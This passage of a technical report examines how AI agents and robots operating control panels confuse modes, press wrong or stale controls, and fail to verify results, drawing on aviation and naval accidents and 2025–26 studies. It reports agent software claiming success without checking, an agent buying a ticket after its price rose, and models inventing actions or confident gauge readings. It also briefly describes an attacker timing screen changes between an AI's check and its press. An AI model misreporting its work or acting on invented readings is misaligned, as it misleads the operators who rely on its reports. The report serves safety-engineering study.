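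The evidence for a mode mix-up is good but not conclusive, because the flight recorders did not store the mode. The Commission of Investigation simulated the last part of the flight in both modes, and vertical speed mode matched the recorded data better. Even the steepest angle the pilots could have entered produced a descent of only about 3,050 feet per minute. Its *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) calls it "quite probable" that the crew either misunderstood the mode or set a wrong value, and describes a fault in the autopilot panel as very improbable.

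The mix-up may also have been easier to make because the modes came in pairs. Steering by heading went with vertical speed, and steering by track over the ground went with flight path angle. The FAA reports that the captain used heading mode to follow the controller's turns. Choosing heading also selected vertical speed for the descent, so a pilot had to press a button before dialling in an angle.

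This panel passes the formal test because the two displays differed by a decimal point, the active mode appeared in letters near the number, and the main flight display also indicated it. Any visible difference is enough to pass, so the test sets only a minimum. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) criticises mode displays that consist of small letters and numbers, which a pilot has to look at directly and then decode. A crew glancing at them could form "a wrong mental picture of the state of the automatic devices".

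Other things also went wrong on the flight. The crew had to change their planned approach late, which suddenly increased their workload, and both pilots concentrated on lining up with the runway. They spoke little and skipped many of the required call-outs. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. The Commission of Investigation listed such factors in no order of importance, so the accident does not show how much the window contributed. But the Commission thought similar lapses in cross-checking could recur "whatever the level of training may be".

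A month after the crash, the Commission of Investigation endorsed the French aviation authority's warning to airlines about confusing the two modes (*Recommendations Concerning the Crew*, 1993). It also asked that the window show values unambiguously in their usual units. The display now adds two zeros in vertical speed mode, so the same entry appears as "-3300".

### USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. The helmsman believed the ship had lost steering. Steering was available throughout, but control of it had moved to the lee helm, another station on the bridge, according to the NTSB's accident summary, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*.

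In the formal model's terms, the station in control is a mode. The same turn of the wheel moves the rudder when the helm has control and does nothing when another station has it. A second mode determined how easily control could pass between stations. The ship was steering in "backup manual", although written guidance made "computer-assisted manual" the normal setting. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S. McCain Collision* explains that a transfer required action by two watchstanders in computer-assisted manual but only one in backup manual. Crews on this and similar ships commonly used backup manual. According to the investigators' findings, as listed by PassageMaker, the lee helm station probably initiated the transfer on its own.

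While the bridge team thought they had lost steering, they did not order the starboard rudder needed to hold the ship's heading, and the ship began to turn to port. The two propeller shafts were also turning at different speeds, which tightened the turn. Three minutes later, according to the Naval Safety Command, a helmsman at the steering station in the stern took control without knowing that his station was already set to 33 degrees of left rudder, and the rudder swung hard left.

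The bridge had an emergency button that would have returned steering control to the bridge. PassageMaker reports that the investigators concluded that pressing it when the steering seemed to fail would likely have prevented the collision.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed backup manual mode as a contributing factor. Goedicke and colleagues put more of the blame on touchscreen menus, but they use the collision as one example in an argument for physical controls. The NTSB's ranking deserves more weight because it is based on an investigation of the accident.

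### Which of these causes apply to an AI operator

Both accidents involved human operators, so applying their lessons to AI is inference. A strained relationship between two pilots has no obvious counterpart in a machine, but an AI could also confuse "-33" with "-3.3". The risk could be greater for a computer-use agent, because a decimal point is only a few pixels wide and may disappear when software shrinks a screenshot.

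AI operators will often start work partway through an operation. A person who takes over a shift normally gets a handover from the previous operator and can ask why the pump is in manual, but an agent may get only a one-line task and a screenshot. If the panel fails the formal test, the agent has no memory of earlier events to supply the missing information.

An AI agent can also lose track of mode changes it made itself. A model works from a limited amount of text and images, called its context, and many agents drop older screenshots to save space. The computer-use agent studied in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) received only its three most recent screenshots and actions along with the current screen. If such an agent put a pump into manual mode at its second step, it would have no record of that action by its sixth. It could keep a written note, but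 the note would be wrong if a technician had since switched the pump back.

The destroyer's accident suggests a problem for systems that let people take over from an AI remotely, like the one at the Chinese substation. If a person takes control from another station and the AI is not told, its commands will stop working. It may conclude that the equipment is broken and try something more drastic. When the person hands control back, the AI may inherit a changed mode or a half-finished setting, as the helmsman in the stern did.

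Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a more theoretical account of such failures in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*. They apply cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, to AI agents, and argue that an agent cannot respond properly to differences in its surroundings that it does not represent internally. They also warn that an agent's picture of its environment can drift from reality without any error message. They advise treating prior knowledge as a hypothesis and testing it with quick exploratory actions before doing anything consequential. This is a position paper, not an experiment, and the advice needs care at a control panel. Clicking a button on a website to find out what it does may be harmless, but pressing "up" on the pump to discover the mode could open the valve. Opening a status page or reading a label would be a safe way to check.

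An AI operator could be much better than a person at checking the mode consistently, because the software that passes its commands to the machine can block each keypress until the model has identified the mode from a fresh image. A human operator who had to make this check 200 times a shift would probably start to skip it, much as the Air Inter crew skipped their call-outs.

### What computer-use agents get wrong

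Choi and colleagues sorted the failures of a computer-use agent running GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, by cause. They tested it mainly on 316 tasks from OSWorld, a collection of desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. The agent misread what the screen showed in 73.1 percent of the tasks. In 67.1 percent, it failed to find an operation that stayed hidden until another action revealed it, such as a command inside a closed menu.

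These percentages are shares of all tasks, including the successful ones, and they overlap because one task could receive several labels. The agent's success rate was 18.3 percent, so roughly nine in ten of the failed tasks involved at least one misread screen. Another AI model assigned the labels, so the figures include its mistakes. It was instructed to assign a label only when it found direct evidence in the record of the run.

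The study does not test mode errors directly, but misreading the screen is similar to mode confusion. Its examples of misreading include believing that a dialog box is open when it is not. An open dialog box is a mode because it determines where the next keystroke goes. The hidden operations also matter because a plant screen may show the mode only on a settings page, and an agent that is poor at finding such pages will also be poor at checking the mode.

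How often each failure occurred depended heavily on the interface. On a set of web tasks, where most controls are visible on the page, hidden operations caused failures in only 8 percent of cases. Industrial screens vary too, so neither figure would apply directly to a plant. GPT-5.4-mini is also much weaker than the best current models, so a stronger model would presumably misread fewer screens.

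When Choi and colleagues also gave the agent full screenshots from earlier, similar tasks, misread screens fell slightly, to 69.6 percent, but failures to find hidden operations rose to 78.8 percent. They attribute the rise to irrelevant detail in the extra images. A more selective system stored only the part of the screen that an action had changed, retrieved examples that fitted the current step, and used a second check before each action to detect whether the agent was already in an erroneous state. With this system, misread screens fell to 32.3 percent and the success rate rose to 27.2 percent.

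Cropping the images accounted for little of that drop, since misread screens stayed at 68.3 percent with cropping alone. The published comparison does not separate the effect of better retrieval from that of the check before each action, so the result is encouraging for a forced mode check but does not establish that the check helped.

A direct test of mode errors would not be hard to build. Testers could show an agent pairs of panels that differ only in their mode, ask for the same outcome on both, and count how often the agent chooses the action that suits the mode. A harder version would change the mode partway through a task, or start the agent just after someone else had changed it. Testers should score what happens on the machine as well as how the agent describes the mode, because an agent could read "MANUAL" aloud correctly and still take an action that suits a different mode.

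### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to show the mode at the control it affects. A label beside the "up" key that changes between "target temperature" and "valve opening" shows what the next press will do, even to an operator who doesn't know what "manual" means on this machine. Writing "-3300" instead of "-33" works similarly. The label has to show the controller's actual mode, not the last one requested, or it will repeat the fault of the indicator light at Three Mile Island.

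Written mode indications suit AI operators better than switch positions, because vision-language models read text much more reliably than they read switch positions. According to the FAA account, European certification rules for the A320's autopilot similarly required that pilots have an indication of the active mode other than the position of the mode button.

Checking the mode before each action is also less useful if the AI operator often misreads the switch. Suppose a two-position switch is in the wrong mode in 2 of every 100 checks, and the AI operator reads it correctly 78.7 percent of the time in either position, the best rate that Izquierdo-Domenech and colleagues measured for switches and selectors. Those 100 checks would catch one or two of the real problems but raise about 21 false alarms. Staff would soon learn to dismiss the alarms. With a text label that the AI operator reads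 correctly 99 percent of the time, the false alarms would fall to about one. Even then, the mode may change between the check and the press, which makes the press a stale action.

An operator can avoid some of this uncertainty by setting the mode instead of reading it, if the panel allows it. With separate "automatic" and "manual" buttons, pressing "automatic" puts the pump in automatic whatever mode it was in before. With a single button that toggles between modes, like the one on the A320, an operator who is wrong about the present mode will switch to the wrong one. Changing the mode can also change other settings. On the A320, it replaced the selected value with whatever the aircraft was doing at that instant, so the operator would then have to recheck the value.

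Mode time-outs help guard against inherited settings. If the pump returns to automatic after ten minutes without a command, the next operator is less likely to find it in a forgotten manual mode. But a time-out is itself an indirect mode change, and an AI operator that pauses to reason or waits for a person's approval may find the pump in a different mode when it resumes. The default mode also has to be safe at any moment, because a pump that returns to automatic while a technician is working on the valve could injure someone.

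Transfers of control between people and machines need stricter safeguards. In the destroyer's normal steering mode, two watchstanders had to act before a transfer was complete. An equivalent rule for an AI operator would require both the station giving up control and the one receiving it to confirm the transfer. It would also require the new operator to read the mode and all the current settings before giving its first command. The destroyer's crew lost this protection by routinely using a mode that lacked it, so the owner would have to make any such mode hard to select and easy to notice.

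Goedicke and colleagues suggest controls that physically reflect what the machine will accept. A button could retract when pressing it would be unsafe, or a generator's connection switch could resist until the generator was in step with the grid. These are mainly design concepts with early prototypes. Some of the resisting controls would give way to extra force so that a person could override them. A robot might mistake the resistance for a sticky button and push harder, unless its designers had taught it what the resistance means.

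## Pressing the right control before the panel changes

An AI operator that has read the panel correctly and knows the machine's mode still has to choose a control, find it, touch it, and finish before the panel changes. For example, to warm the water by five degrees with the pump in automatic, it has to choose the "up" key, find it among its neighbours, press it exactly five times, and finish before anyone switches the pump to manual. A robot can choose and find the right key and still miss it with its finger. A computer-use agent's mouse goes exactly where the agent sends it, but the agent can send it to the wrong place or too late.

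### Matching the manual to the panel

Grounding means linking an intended control, such as "the stop button", to its exact place on the panel. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Operation of Home Appliances by Reading User Manuals*, describe a robot system called ApBot that does this for appliances it has never seen before. It works in six steps:

1. A vision-language model reads the manual and writes a description of the appliance that software can use. The description lists the settings, their possible values and the effect of each control. Simple programs check it for errors, such as a step that contains no valid action, and the model gets up to three more attempts.
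2. Three detectors search a picture of the panel. One outlines distinct regions, one looks for buttons, dials and switches, and one reads printed text. The system pools the results, drops near-duplicates and asks the model whether each remaining region really holds a control.
3. The model matches the actions in the manual to these regions. If several regions fit one action, it prefers a region with a clear physical edge, and an icon over plain text. If no region fits, the system deletes the action.
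4. Ordinary code works out the number of presses, for example four presses of "+" to go from 1 to 5.
5. A depth camera near the robot's hand measures the shape of the button's surface. From this, the software calculates which direction points straight out of the button.
6. The gripper lines up with that direction, tilted slightly so that less of it touches the panel. It first moves to a point directly above the button and then advances to 0.1 cm beyond the estimated surface.

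Zhang and colleagues tested the planning and grounding on simulators of 30 appliances, with ten instructions for each. A task failed if any setting was wrong. The table shows the percentage of tasks that succeeded when a model chose from numbered regions in a picture, when it chose from a list of controls that ApBot had already located, and when the full system was used.

| Appliance | Settings per task | Model with picture | Model with located controls | Full ApBot |
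|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumidifier | 1 | 80 | 96 | 98 |
| Bottle washer | 2 | 46 | 74 | 100 |
| Rice cooker | 3 | 40 | 74 | 96 |
| Microwave oven | 4 | 22 | 32 | 86 |
| Bread maker | 5 | 22 | 34 | 88 |
| Washing machine | 6 | 32 | 52 | 90 |

Locating the controls in advance raised average success from about 40 percent to about 60 percent. When the model worked only from the picture, it sometimes chose a neighbouring button because it matched a printed label to the wrong control. The written description of the appliance, the code that counted presses, and corrections after each group of presses raised success further, to 93 percent. The main model was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the picture-only scores probably understate what current models can do.

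The way ApBot corrects itself would be dangerous on some machines. If the display doesn't show the expected value, the robot keeps operating the same control until a value repeats, which lets it learn the full cycle. In one simulated run, it turned a microwave's function dial nine times, through settings for two individual heaters, both heaters together, convection and "Off". This does little harm on an oven that has not started, but on a selector switch for live equipment it would put the equipment through every state on the dial.

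Zhang and colleagues also examined 18 failed instructions. Three failed because of grounding errors, often on soft-touch panels or icon-only buttons with no physical edge. The other 15 failed because of mistakes in the description of the appliance. Raised, labelled buttons on an industrial cabinet should therefore be easier to ground than the controls on a glass-fronted cooker, but a wrong or outdated manual would cause description errors for either.

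The tests on a real robot arm provide less evidence of reliability. The arm operated a blender, an induction cooker and a water dispenser, but the published 90 percent average success rate for these appliances comes from simulations. That rate measures how often the system chose the right presses without testing whether a robot finger landed on the buttons.

### Lower scores on harder tasks

Other researchers obtained much worse results with ApBot. In *Scaling Manual-Grounded Appliance Manipulation with Data Synthesis and Unified Planning*, Long, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a training set of nearly 54,000 tasks from 2,120 manuals, called UseAppliance, and used it to train a fairly small model, AppliancePlan. On 100 simulated appliances that match real manuals, AppliancePlan planned 31.4 percent of tasks correctly from start to finish, compared with 2.1 percent for ApBot and 0.4 percent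 for ManualPlan, the planner from an earlier benchmark called CheckManual.

The gap between 93 and 2.1 percent for the same system comes largely from differences between the tests. The newer tasks include opening doors, moving food and turning a knob by a given angle. ApBot was not designed to open doors or load appliances, and Long and colleagues point out that its list of actions cannot express a rotation angle. They also blame the design of both older systems, which pass results through a chain of separate modules, so that errors build up.

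The grounding test gave each model the manual pages, a picture of the appliance and the name of a part, and asked it to draw a box around the part. The score is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. AppliancePlan averaged 23 percent, GPT-5 12 percent and ApBot 11 percent.

A low score does not always mean a missed press. A box centred on the button but twice as wide and twice as high scores only 25 percent, yet a finger aimed at its middle would hit the button. A box of the right size that is off by half the button's width scores 33 percent and puts the finger on the button's edge. Still, averages this low probably include many boxes that miss the part altogether. Pressing a neighbouring button is more dangerous than pressing bare metal because it may start a pump, so a test for AI operators should count how often the aimed point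 falls on the right control and how often it falls on a different one.

AppliancePlan succeeded in 40 percent of tasks on a real robot arm, which attempted ten tasks on each of six household appliances. GPT-5 and ApBot each succeeded in 3.33 percent. The team helped the robot with grounding by building a three-dimensional computer model of each appliance and using software to fit it to the camera's view, so the 40 percent mainly measures planning and handling.

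A plant with a few types of cabinet could provide that help by measuring every button once and giving the robot the positions. The robot would then only have to find the cabinet and confirm that it was the right one, which matters in a row of identical cabinets.

### Controls on a screen, and controls that are missing

A computer-use agent locates a control by its pixel coordinates, so one scaling error can shift every click. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on desktop tasks with screenshots shrunk from 1920 × 1080 pixels to 1280 × 720. A button at (800, 400) in the shrunken screenshot was at (1200, 600) on the real screen. The test software made this conversion, but one of the two models, Qwen3.8-27B, gave coordinates for a different image size until the researchers stated the correct size in its instructions. An engineer can catch such errors with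 a few trial clicks on a dummy screen, and should repeat the trial after any change of model or monitor.

IndusGCC contains 448 tasks recorded on software that people use to control industrial equipment. It grades the control scripts that a model writes but does not run them on live equipment. A good score would therefore show that a model can write the right steps, but not whether its clicks would hit their targets after a window has moved or whether the machine would accept them.

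Sometimes the control an agent needs is not on the panel, perhaps because the manual describes another version of the machine. The agent may then invent an action, such as clicking where it expects the button to be. MIRAGE-Bench tests language-model agents for this. Newer models should do it less often, but many of the models that Shen and colleagues tested in 2026 still gave confident readings for unreadable gauges. Anyone choosing a model for a control panel should therefore test each candidate on tasks where a button is missing, and count how often it stops instead of guessing.

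ApBot deletes any action that matches nothing on the panel, which is a good safeguard here. Every task that needs that action then fails, but this is usually much better than pressing something else. The rule only works if the model reports that nothing matches. If it accepts a similar-looking button as a match, the robot will press that button.

### What can go wrong at the fingertip

A robot that has chosen and located the right control can still operate it badly:

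- The finger lands on a neighbouring button, or presses two buttons at once.
- One intended press registers twice. On a "+" key this adds one step too many, and on a key that toggles between on and off it cancels the command.
- The press is too light to register, and the robot continues as if it had worked.
- The press lasts too long. Many appliances treat a long press as a different command, such as a child lock, or start changing the value rapidly.
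- The robot turns a knob past the intended position, perhaps into a mode it never meant to select.
- The arm hides the display at the moment when the value changes.

ApBot's extra 1 mm of travel prevents small depth-measurement errors and slack in the arm from making a press too light, but it can't make up for larger errors. If the button is 2 mm farther away than the camera measured, the finger stops 1 mm short, and if the button is 2 mm nearer, the finger pushes 3 mm into it. A person feels the click and stops pushing, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ApBot has no sense of touch and plan to add one. ApBot also cannot operate touchscreens.

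A robot arm is more likely to make a mistake when a task needs many presses. In the simulations, an instruction for the induction cooker took 16.5 actions on average. If the arm got each action right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would finish such a task without a mistake about 85 percent of the time. Entering a value directly on a keypad, where the panel has one, would avoid much of this risk.

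The UseAppliance data include three types of disturbance that resemble these slips: a wrong number of presses, a knob turned to the wrong angle, and a part such as a door that changes state unexpectedly. On the benchmark's test of recovery from disturbances, AppliancePlan chose the right next action in 37 percent of cases and GPT-5 in 30 percent. For now, preventing a slip, for instance with a guard around a critical button, is safer than relying on the model to correct it.

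The display is hidden partly because of where the camera is. ApBot's camera sits near its hand, so it moves close to the panel whenever the robot presses something. Long and colleagues used a second camera that viewed the scene from outside. At a control panel, a fixed camera could keep the display in view as long as the arm did not block it.

### When a correct action arrives too late

A stale action is one that was right for the panel the AI saw but wrong for the panel it reached. Su and colleagues define it for a computer-use agent. At step k, the agent takes a screenshot, o_k, and reasons about it. It sends its action, a_k, at a later time, t_act, when the screen shows s(t_act). The function v(a, s) equals 1 if action a is valid on screen s and 0 if it is not. A stale action is one whose validity has dropped by the time it arrives:

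v(a_k, o_k) > v(a_k, s(t_act))

Because v can only be 0 or 1, this is true only if the action was valid on the screenshot and invalid when it arrived. A click aimed at the wrong button is not stale, because v is 0 both times. A click also does not become stale just because a clock on the screen has changed. If the agent sees the pump in automatic and decides to press "up", and a technician switches the pump to manual before the press, the action is stale even though the key has not moved.

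In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks. The delay between the screenshot and the action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds, which is long by the standards of machinery. Most of this delay is the model's reasoning time. A robot also needs time to move its arm.

The risk depends on how this delay compares with the rate at which the panel changes. If changes come at random, on average once every M seconds, and the AI acts T seconds after looking, the share of actions that meet a changed panel is:

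share = 1 − e^(−T/M)

If a panel changes at random, once a minute on average, and the AI takes 5 seconds between looking at the panel and pressing a control, the panel will have changed before about 8 percent of presses (1 − e^(−5/60)). If the AI looks again 0.2 seconds before the press and cancels it if anything has changed, it can miss only changes in those last 0.2 seconds, and the share falls to about 0.3 percent.

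Real panels change less regularly than this. Changes come in bursts during a start-up or a fault, when T/M rises sharply and a wrong press also does the most damage. But most changes on a large panel don't affect the control the AI is about to press, which lowers the risk.

Su and colleagues' measurements show how much that second point matters. They ran an agent on 100 tasks from OSWorld, the collection of desktop tasks that Choi and colleagues also used. In 17.4 percent of steps, the screen changed significantly between the screenshot and the action. They counted all of these actions as stale because they could not tell from their logs whether an action was still valid. When they counted only actions whose target area had changed, the figure was 1.2 percent. The true rate could lie between the two or below both, since some changes at the target are harmless.

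The problem is much larger on pages that keep changing. Su and colleagues also used 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, which includes live dashboards, rotating picture displays and games. When they ran their system without its final check before each action, the target area had changed in 15.9 percent of the actions aimed at a particular spot. A plant display with live values and alarms is probably more like these pages than like a spreadsheet.

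### Looking again before the press

The obvious defence is to check the panel immediately before acting. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, built such a check for agents that use a web browser. While the agent reasons, the browser records changes to the page's elements, text and layout. If the software finds any recorded change just before the agent acts, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

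They tested the check on 14 cases in which a page changed at an awkward moment. They ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. The agent failed all 14 cases without the check and none with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action. These scores count wrong actions, not finished tasks, so an agent that always stopped would also score perfectly.

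A warning in the agent's instructions to be careful about page changes had no measurable effect. The agent had already taken its screenshot, so it could not see later changes however careful it was. At a plant, a written procedure telling the AI to "watch for changes" would probably also achieve little unless the software made it look again.

Jiang and colleagues also tested ten open-source agents without the check. Seven acted at screen coordinates, and all seven failed when the layout changed, for example when an advertisement moved to where the intended button had been. The other three passed the layout cases because they named the page element they wanted to click. If that element moved, the click followed it, and if it disappeared, the click usually failed without hitting anything else.

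All ten agents failed when the layout stayed the same but the information changed. In one case, the agent was told to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less. The price rose to $700 while the agent was reasoning, and it bought the ticket anyway. In a plant, an AI told to open a valve if the pressure is below 6 bar could make the same mistake if the pressure rises past 6 bar just after it looks. The agents also failed when a one-time code expired before they entered it.

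A robot at a button panel is in roughly the same situation as those three agents. The buttons don't move, but their effects and the values on the displays can change. On some machines, the keys beside a screen also change function with the page shown. If the page changes before the robot presses a key, the robot can hit the key it intended and give the wrong command, just like an agent that clicks at old coordinates.

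### Stops that are missed and stops that are needless

Xu's defence, PUSV, works from the screen image, so it does not depend on a browser. Before each click, it compares a small square around the target with the same square in the earlier screenshot. It then compares the rest of the screen, and finally looks for new windows with words such as "warning" in their titles. PUSV stopped the click in all 180 trials in which the screen visibly changed beforehand, and it raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials.

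In 45 trials, the button looked the same but clicking it now had a different result. PUSV stopped the click in only one of these trials, and it did so because of unrelated flicker in the browser. Checking the display again does not reveal this kind of change, just as it does not reveal a hidden mode.

When Su and colleagues tested PUSV again on their changing web pages, it lowered the agent's task completion rate from 39.5 to 33.3 percent. On the nine dashboard tasks, the rate fell from 70.4 to 51.9 percent. The researchers explain that PUSV cannot tell a harmless refresh from a change that matters. It cancels a click if more than 0.2 percent of the pixels outside the target square have changed noticeably, which on an ordinary monitor is about the area of a square 64 pixels wide. A few live readings on a plant screen could exceed that threshold every second.

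Such stops can prevent an agent from acting at all. If a screen changes at random about once a second, any change cancels the press, and the agent needs 5 seconds for each new decision, completing one press would take about 148 attempts on average, or more than 12 minutes. That delay would be too long in an emergency, and staff would be tempted to switch the check off.

The check also takes time, and how much depends on the setup. Xu measured less than 0.1 seconds, while Su and colleagues measured 1.4 seconds per click for their version. If the whole 1.4 seconds fell between the second look and the press, the panel would change before the press in about 2.3 percent of actions in the once-a-minute example, instead of 0.3 percent. Engineers should therefore time the gap between the second look and the press on the equipment they will use.

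### A second model that keeps watching

Su and colleagues propose NightWatch, which uses a small, fast model to monitor the screen while the main model reasons. Whenever the screen changes noticeably, the small model answers fixed questions about it, such as whether a dialog box or an error message has appeared. Before a click, it also checks whether the target is still there, is covered, or has changed in a way that matters. Based on the results, fixed rules can interrupt the main model's reasoning, cancel a click, or signal that the screen has settled and the agent can look at it again.

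In one example, which resembles control room work, an agent had to acknowledge alarms on a server dashboard. About a second after it began reasoning about one alarm, a second server turned red. NightWatch interrupted the reasoning, and the agent started again from the new screen and acknowledged the new alarm. Checks that run only before the click would have let the agent finish its reasoning first.

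On the changing web pages, 3.6 percent of aimed actions had a target that had changed when the full system was used, compared with 15.9 percent without the final check. The agent completed 44.2 percent of tasks, compared with 39.5 percent without the watcher, but that difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and there was no improvement with a smaller main model. On the dashboards, success rose from 70.4 to 81.5 percent, though nine tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion. On the ordinary desktop tasks, the share of aimed actions with changed targets fell only from 1.2 to 0.8 percent, and the main benefit was less waiting.

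Much of that benefit came from better timing of the agent's next look at the screen. Agents usually pause for a fixed time after each action. Half of the desktop screens settled within 1.22 seconds, but the slowest 1 percent took more than 15.8 seconds, so no fixed pause suits them all. With the usual pauses, the agent based 9.6 percent of its steps on a screen that was still changing. NightWatch cut this to 2.6 percent. A large valve may take much longer to finish moving than a web page takes to settle, so a pause that works in an office program could be far too short at a plant.

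NightWatch does not stop an action because of an ordinary change in a number elsewhere on the screen. Before a click, it checks the target and looks for new dialog boxes. During reasoning, it checks for dialogs, errors and page changes. This gap would matter for machinery, because if the pressure passed 6 bar without setting off an alarm, the click on "open valve" would still go ahead. Jiang and colleagues' check would catch that change, but only because it stops for nearly every change.

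A better check for an AI operator would cover exactly the facts behind its decision. Along with the command to open the valve, the AI would list its conditions: the valve is closed, the mode is manual, and the pressure is below 6 bar. Ordinary software would reread those three items just before the press and ignore everything else. This extends the published defences, and none of these studies tested it. The check would miss a change in any condition the AI left off its list, so engineers should write the list themselves for routine operations.

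NightWatch also cancels an action at most twice per step, so that a page that keeps changing cannot delay the agent indefinitely. This is sensible for office work. But at a hazardous machine, two cancelled attempts are a sign that the process is unsettled, and the AI should stop and call a person instead of acting on the third try.

ApBot pauses when its finger is directly above the button, which is the natural time for a robot to look at the panel again. The finger then has only a short distance to travel, but this could easily take longer than 0.2 seconds, and the hand may block the view. A fixed camera could watch the display while the finger moves, provided that the robot can still stop it in time.

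None of these defences makes the AI faster. On 21 of the 49 changing web tasks, the agent failed every time with or without NightWatch. It spent 9.1 seconds per step reasoning in those tasks, and the screen often changed sooner than that. Starting again from a fresh screenshot does not help if the new decision will also be out of date. An AI operator of this kind should not have jobs that need a response within a few seconds, even if it is accurate when it has more time.

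Someone who can alter what a screen shows could also time a change to fall between the robot's last check of the screen and its press. Checking just before pressing makes this harder, because it shortens the gap from seconds to a fraction of a second and an outsider cannot easily predict when the gap will come. Some gap remains because checking and pressing are still separate operations.

Completely closing the gap between the AI's last look and its action would take help from the system that receives the command. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action with a condition attached and carry it out only if the condition still holds at that moment, or could briefly freeze the relevant part of the page. A machine's controller could accept a conditional command such as "open the valve if the pressure is below 6 bar", since it reads the pressure continuously. Freezing is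 less suitable, because the pressure can keep rising while the display is frozen. An ordinary push button can't take a condition, so an AI that works through the buttons would still depend on its own last look.

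## Checking what the action did

Verification means checking that an action had its intended effect, using evidence other than the command itself. Pressing the right button at the right moment can still fail to do what the operator wanted. The machine may receive the command but not carry it out, for instance because an interlock blocks it. The effect may also take minutes to appear, as when an oven heats up, or appear where the operator is not looking, as when a switch in one room controls a light in another.

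A reply from the machine is weak evidence that an action had its intended effect. According to the manual for RealMan's robot arms, a successful reply shows only that the arm received the request. An AI operator that treats such a reply as proof that the action is complete makes the same mistake as the crew at Three Mile Island, who thought an indicator light showed a valve's position when it showed only the command sent to the valve.

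Better evidence is usually available further along the path from the button to the process. When an operator turns up the heater in a water tank, the panel shows the new setting once the controller accepts it, the heater draws more current once the command is carried out, and the water gets warmer if the command has worked. Only the warmer water is the effect the operator wanted, but the other two signs appear sooner and help locate a fault.

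### Software that reports success too early

A computer-use agent relies on other software to take screenshots, turn its decisions into clicks and return the results. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, collected 335 failures of this layer from 40 open-source applications. In each, the agent's picture of the task no longer matched the live screen. The result was incorrect in 86.6 percent of them, and in 119 the software behaved wrongly without any crash or error that would have stopped the run.

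The study sorts the failures into 11 patterns, several of which concern verification. One browser agent, Skyvern, marked an action as completed as soon as it had sent it, without checking the page again. Another program reported success for a key press before the operating system had redrawn the screen, so the next screenshot still showed the old state. A third reported saving a file when it had written nothing. In a fourth case, an agent failed to send a message because its own status window covered the "send" button and received the click.

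In 65 percent of the applications, more than for any other pattern, the software let the agent repeat an action without checking whether the last attempt had changed anything. In one program, taking a screenshot closed the drop-down menu that the agent had just opened. The agent saw a closed menu, opened it again and took another screenshot, and could have continued indefinitely. Better vision would not have shown the agent that the screenshot was closing the menu.

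These numbers measure how widespread such defects are, not how often an action fails. Shao and colleagues started from bug reports, confirmed 99 defects and then searched the other applications for the same mistakes. They warn that their scenarios may miss specialised uses such as hardware control. A plant owner should still expect similar defects in any agent software, because 90 percent of the applications had more than one type.

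They propose that the agent check the outcome on the screen before reporting success. They also built a program that searches an agent's code for places where such checks are missing. On 20 further applications, it found 86 of 112 known defects and raised 64 false alarms. That is good enough to guide a code review before anyone connects the agent to equipment, but testing would still have to find the defects the program misses.

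### How well models predict and recognise a result

Even with honest software in between, the model has to know what a successful result looks like. Lin, Yu and Karlsson (2025), in *SWITCH*, built a benchmark for this from everyday devices. Ten trained people filmed themselves operating light switches, printers, microwaves, lifts and other equipment. The benchmark covers 351 tasks on 98 real devices, and its 1,489 multiple-choice questions test five abilities:

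1. Answering questions about the state of a panel and the purpose of an action.
2. Finding and interpreting the relevant controls.
3. Choosing an action.
4. Predicting how the device or its surroundings will change.
5. Verifying the result, which includes planning a check and recognising the expected state.

On the first three abilities, the best of six models scored between 71 and 75 percent when the question came with a picture and the answers were in words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the last two. In every case the model saw a still picture of the situation.

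| Model | Predict the change, answers in words | Predict the change, answers as pictures | Plan a check, answers in words | Recognise the expected state, answers in words | Recognise the expected state, answers as pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 | 59 | 73 | 77 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 41 | 81 | 75 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 42 | 73 | 77 | 37 |
| Gemma3-4B | 60 | 27 | 50 | 54 | 22 |
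| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69 | 30 | 60 | 69 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 71 | 33 | 75 | 81 | 49 |

The models could often describe what should happen but were much worse at picking it out of several pictures. An AI operator needs the second skill because it has to compare a camera image or screenshot with the result it expects. Four of the models also accept video. When they were given a video of the situation instead of a still picture, their scores on questions with picture answers rose to between 50 and 59 percent for predicting the change. Three of the four also got better at recognising the expected state, but the best score there stayed at 49 percent.

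About 53 percent of the errors the researchers analysed came from misjudging a detailed state, such as whether water was flowing. In one, a model given the instruction to turn on a light accepted a video of someone turning it off as the right action. This kind of error is especially bad for verification because the operator always knows what it was trying to do. One precaution, which the study did not test, is to ask a model what the panel shows without telling it the purpose of the action, then have ordinary software compare the answer with the intended result.

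Another 11 percent came from misunderstanding how a device works. Models took the lit arrow on a lift's display to mean that someone had called the lift, when it is the lit button that shows this. The remaining 36 percent came from failing to adapt to the situation. For example, after pressing the button, a person steps back to see which lift arrives, but models chose to wait where they were, with most of the doors out of view.

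Gemini 2.5 Flash planned checks better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to choose a physical action, such as moving, when it only needed to wait. The difference was four questions out of 48, so it is weak evidence about the two models, but a tendency to act instead of waiting would be dangerous at a machine that responds slowly.

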